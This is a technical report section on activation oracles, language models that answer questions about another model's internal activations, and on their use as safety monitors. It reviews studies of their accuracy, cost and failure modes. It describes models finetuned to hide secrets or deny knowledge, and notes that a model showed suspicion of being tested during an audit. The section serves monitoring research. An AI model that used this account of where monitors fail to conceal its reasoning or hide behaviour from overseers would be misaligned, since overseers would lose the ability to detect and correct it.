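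A developer could also train a linear probe for each category in the constitution, because the prompts and answers generated from it already belong to known categories. With 50 categories and the 46-layer model from the earlier example, scoring a token would take about 19 million operations, less than 1% of what a 4-billion-parameter text classifier needs. The probes might confuse similar categories, since a synthetic answer about purifying a chemical will often mention acquiring it. To test them, the developer would need exchanges that people had labelled by category, including harmless ones from working chemists and biologists.

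## Language models that answer questions about activations

A developer who trains a linear probe for each category of a policy needs labelled examples of each one. A language model that accepts activations as input could remove this need, because the developer could add a concept just by writing a new question, such as "Is the speaker making a threat?" *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced a way to train such a model. Later work has improved the method, but many of the models' answers are still vague or wrong, and it can be hard to tell whether they come from the activations at all.

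### From a question to a score

The monitored model processes a conversation, and the developer saves its activations at one layer. A separate answering model, usually a finetuned copy of the monitored one, then receives a prompt with one placeholder token for each saved activation, followed by the question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert the activations after the answering model's second layer. If h is the answering model's own vector at a placeholder and v is the saved activation, the new vector is

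h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The formula scales v to the length of h and adds the result to h. For example, if h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 20), then h has length 5, the scaled activation is (0, 5), and h′ = (3, 9). The remaining layers process h′ like any other vector, so attention can pass its information to the question's tokens.

Pan and colleagues had instead replaced the placeholder's vector at the first layer. Karvonen and colleagues also tried replacement, but switched to addition because the vectors at the placeholders became up to 100,000 times longer during training. Because of the scaling, activations of (0, 2) and (0, 20) would produce the same h′, so the answering model doesn't receive the activation's overall strength, which a linear probe can use.

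To turn the answer into a detection score, a developer can compare the values that the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its next word, before it converts them into probabilities:

score = value of "Yes" − value of "No"

Using the answering model's scores works much better than using its written answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one such model could detect sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The model's written answers were right 50% of the time, which is chance, but its scores had an AUROC of 0.83. The model tended to answer "No" whatever the question. A negative score means "No", so if sycophantic replies score −2 and honest ones −5, for example, every written answer is "No", but a threshold of −3.5 separates the two perfectly.

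The right threshold can differ for every question, so a developer who adds a concept still needs data to set its threshold. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their models are not calibrated and often give a definite answer even when the models' confidence is low.

### Training on questions with known answers

Training an answering model requires activations paired with questions and correct answers. In *LatentQA*, a language model writes an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, along with questions and answers about it. The monitored model follows the instruction in a conversation, and the researchers save its activations. Some examples omit the activations of the instruction itself, so the answering model has to infer the persona from the activations of the user's message or the reply.

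Karvonen and colleagues call their answering models Activation Oracles. They kept these questions and added two other tasks.

| Task | Examples | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about instructions | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? |
| Yes-or-no classification | 336,000 | Is this a negative review? |
| Predicting nearby text | 600,000 | Which tokens came before this? |

Predicting nearby text requires no labels, so researchers can generate as many examples as they like. In one experiment with 400,000 training examples, using 60% of them for this task improved most test results, even though fewer question-and-answer examples remained. Training an oracle took 10 hours on one H100 graphics card for Qwen3-8B and 90 hours of H200 time for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers also trained oracles for Gemma 2 9B and Claude Haiku 3.5.

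The oracles could also answer questions from seven classification datasets that Karvonen and colleagues had kept out of training, while untrained copies of the models scored close to chance. Most of these questions required only easy distinctions, because the researchers usually created a "no" example by replacing the right label with a random wrong one, such as "sport" for an article about a chemistry grant. A monitor needs to make finer distinctions, such as between a threat and a warning, and these tests provide little evidence of whether the oracles can do so.

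### Extracting secrets

The main tests used models that researchers had finetuned to keep secrets. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B each gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle received activations from a conversation in which the user demanded the word, along with the question "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On versions of Llama 3.3 70B that followed a hidden, encoded instruction, the oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

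In a third test, Gemma models had learned to treat the user as male or female but deny knowing the user's gender. The oracle identified the gender correctly in 97% of cases. It outperformed the best earlier method using internals, which relied on SAE features.

The oracles had never trained on activations from finetuned models, so these results show that they can transfer to unfamiliar settings. But on one of the three tests, a method that used no activations did better. In that method, the model continues a user's message that begins with words like "The secret is".

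Karvonen and colleagues also asked what the secret word was, not whether the model was hiding one, and they didn't include ordinary models with no secret word. A monitor has to decide whether a concept is present, and an oracle that can name a secret word might also name one when there is none.

### Whether the answer comes from the activations

An answering model, or oracle, may use activations only to reconstruct the text and then answer from that, which researchers call text inversion. Such an oracle can still correctly flag a plainly written threat, but it would have no obvious advantage over a text classifier, which works from the exact words instead of an imperfect reconstruction. Oracles would be more useful where the text is misleading, for instance when a model conceals something.

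In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) compared answering questions from activations with answering them from the text alone. The questions asked for facts such as a country's currency. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the *LatentQA* data, answered 64% correctly from activations, and the ordinary version of the same model answered 64% correctly from the text. For a Mistral model of the same size, the figures were 61% from activations and 68% from text.

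The researchers then trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations and answered the questions from its reconstructions. For most of the facts, this worked about as well as the *LatentQA* method, so success on such questions is not evidence that an answering model has extracted anything from the activations beyond the text.

Li and colleagues finetuned the monitored model on biographies of invented people to teach it facts that would not appear in its input, which then contained only a person's name. The answering model named the right country for 72% of people whose details fitted their names. After the researchers shuffled the details, so that a person with an Egyptian name might come from Italy, it was right for 3%. When the countries were invented too, it was never right. On the shuffled data, its answers matched the original details better than those the monitored model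 had learned, so it was probably inferring the countries from the names.

In the reverse test, only the answering model had learned about the people. It still answered correctly 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time or more, but it would not easily explain the 45%. The knowledge must have come from the answering model.

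Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the shuffled test, and their broader training helped. Accuracy was about 14% for the open models, up from 5% without training, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Some of the information in these answers does come from the activations. But the open models that had learned the facts could state them more than 80% of the time when asked directly, so the oracles recovered only a small part of what those models had learned.

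Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested oracles on identical words that came after different problems. They gave Qwen3-32B maths problems that were either complete or missing a necessary detail. They picked 54 neutral phrases from its reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", that could follow either kind of problem. The oracle received activations from these phrases only and was asked whether the problem was missing a detail. It could have told the two kinds apart by using what attention had carried forward, but it gave the same answer to both for 53 of the 54 phrases. It also reported a missing detail 59% of the time when nothing was missing.

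Another control is to ask the oracle a question without inserting any activations. Jakkli and colleagues tried this with topics that Chinese models avoid, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The oracle revealed the censored facts more readily without activations than with them. It already had the knowledge because it was a copy of the original model, and finetuning seems to have weakened the censorship. The oracle would have seemed to be uncovering hidden thoughts to a developer who looked only at its answers with activations.

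Some results are more encouraging. Jakkli and colleagues pushed a model's activations slightly towards talking like a pirate, and the oracle detected the change even though another language model found nothing unusual in the text. They also asked the oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Roughly 5% of its answers were specific, correct and impossible for a language model to infer from the preceding text. But when they changed the reason and kept the final words the same, every correct new answer repeated a keyword from just before those words.

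Bauer and colleagues tried to train oracles that depend less on text inversion. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle had to answer the question from the first part's activations. This and other changes, including using activations from five layers instead of one, raised the average score on their tests from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. They also report clear improvement on a test that uses identical tokens from different contexts.

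For monitoring, the most important control is a text model with the same training. Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same task as the oracle but gave it the full text instead of activations, and it did about as well. They ran this comparison only once and don't regard it as strong evidence. They point out that if the result held for all tasks, oracles would be no more useful than text models as monitors, though they could still help researchers find out what a particular activation contains.

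### Accuracy compared with probes

Few studies measure how well an oracle detects a safety-relevant concept. On a sycophancy test, Jakkli and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.60 for an oracle and 0.77 for a probe trained on raw activations, but they tested the probe on its own training data, which favours it. Bauer and colleagues attribute the earlier poor results to the bias towards "No", but a constant bias doesn't change an AUROC unless the AUROC is calculated from the written answers. The small size of the test may matter more. With ten prompts of each kind, an AUROC of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.13, so much of the gap between 0.60 and 0.83 could be chance.

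Bauer and colleagues also trained oracles for specific tasks, using data from Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues' (2026) *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*. One task is to predict whether a model will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. On unfamiliar data, all the probes had an AUROC above 0.90, while GPT-5.2 did worse than chance when it judged the text. A simple word-frequency classifier also did much better than GPT-5.2, so the text contained useful signals that GPT-5.2 did not use.

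After training on these tasks, the oracles often matched linear probes but never significantly outperformed them. A developer who already has labelled examples of a concept therefore has little reason to use an oracle. Any advantage would have to be on concepts without labelled examples, where the evidence consists of a few small tests.

### Vague and invented answers

An oracle's free-form answers can also be too vague to be useful. Jakkli and colleagues found that 49% of answers were vague or generic in 77 tests on reasoning about maths, physics and logic. Others were specific but wrong. For example, an oracle mentioned the letters in "BANANA" when the model was working out how to arrange plates.

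Bauer and colleagues found that the oracle made fewer invented claims when they supplied activations from more tokens. Doubling the strength of the inserted activations also raised the score for avoiding invented claims from 79% to 85%. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes a later attempt to reduce such errors by changing the training with a method called AVPO.

Another remedy is to ask the same question several times and accept an answer only when most of the answers agree. On the secret-word test, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 47% of the time. When they drew ten answers per item and required at least eight to agree, 94% of the accepted answers were right, but they accepted an answer for only 19% of the items. The filter discarded about three fifths of the correct answers and required generating ten times as many answers. This suits an auditor who wants a few reliable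 leads better than a monitor that has to classify every message.

The wording of the question also affects the answers. For each secret-keeping test, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions and reported results for the one that did better on validation data. Bauer and colleagues found that wording affects accuracy much more than AUROC, which is another reason to use the score instead of the written answer. A developer would still have to settle on one wording before setting a threshold.

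### Descriptions without a question

All these methods learn from questions with known answers, which limits what researchers can train them on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two models together at Anthropic. One describes an activation h in words, and the other tries to rebuild h from the description alone. Training minimises the average of

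‖h − ĥ‖²

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. This is the reconstruction error of an SAE, with a short text in place of feature strengths. The descriptions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

An SAE can describe an activation only with features from its dictionary, while text can in principle express any concept. But a natural language autoencoder isn't trained specifically to mention the concept a monitor is meant to detect. If a threat accounts for 1% of the variance, leaving it out of the description increases the reconstruction error very little. To build a detector, a developer would also need a text classifier or a keyword search to check the descriptions, and either would add errors.

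The descriptions can contain false details too. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. But Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, writes in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* that the descriptions are usually guesses about the surrounding text.

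Anthropic used its method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Suspicion of being tested appeared in the descriptions more often for test transcripts than for real users' conversations, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. This pattern is expected if the method works, but a false positive rate can't be calculated from it because nobody knows in which conversations the model really suspected a test.

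### Granularity and cost

Questions are more flexible than an SAE's dictionary of features, which is fixed after training. If the dictionary has no feature for malformed database code, a developer could ask an oracle about it instead. The developer could also ask whether a support agent is collecting card details for a refund the customer requested, a distinction that GAVEL's e-commerce rule misses.

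It is much less certain that an oracle would answer such questions correctly. The oracles that Jakkli and colleagues tested sometimes got the whole subject of a problem wrong, and none of these studies tests whether an oracle can tell closely related kinds of misuse apart. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists generalisation as a technical challenge for *LatentQA*.

The amount of computation depends mainly on how many activations the oracle receives. The placeholders come before the question, so the oracle can process them once for all questions, as in prompted probing. In the earlier example of ten 40-token questions about a 1,000-token conversation, an oracle that receives all 1,000 activations processes 1,400 tokens, more than the conversation contains. With only ten activations, it processes 410 tokens, but its answers will probably contain more fabrications.

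Even the version that uses less computation needs far more than linear probes do. An oracle with 8 billion parameters needs about 6.6 trillion operations to process 410 tokens. Ten linear probes on activations with 4,096 components need about 82 million for the whole conversation, or one eighty-thousandth as many. An oracle would therefore make more sense as the second stage of a cascade, where it would be an alternative to a finetuned text classifier.

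When Li and colleagues trained a Mistral model to answer questions about Llama's activations, its accuracy on currencies was zero, compared with 79% for a Llama model. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports better results by training a small adapter for each monitored model, which translates that model's activations for a shared oracle. This approach might let a company use one oracle for several models.

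None of these studies reports a false positive rate on ordinary traffic, although a developer could estimate it from a random sample of messages, as with SAE features. A developer would need labelled threats to measure how many the oracle catches. Llorente-Saguer's simplest probe needed only about 50 examples per class, so a developer with enough labelled threats to test an oracle could probably train a linear probe as well.
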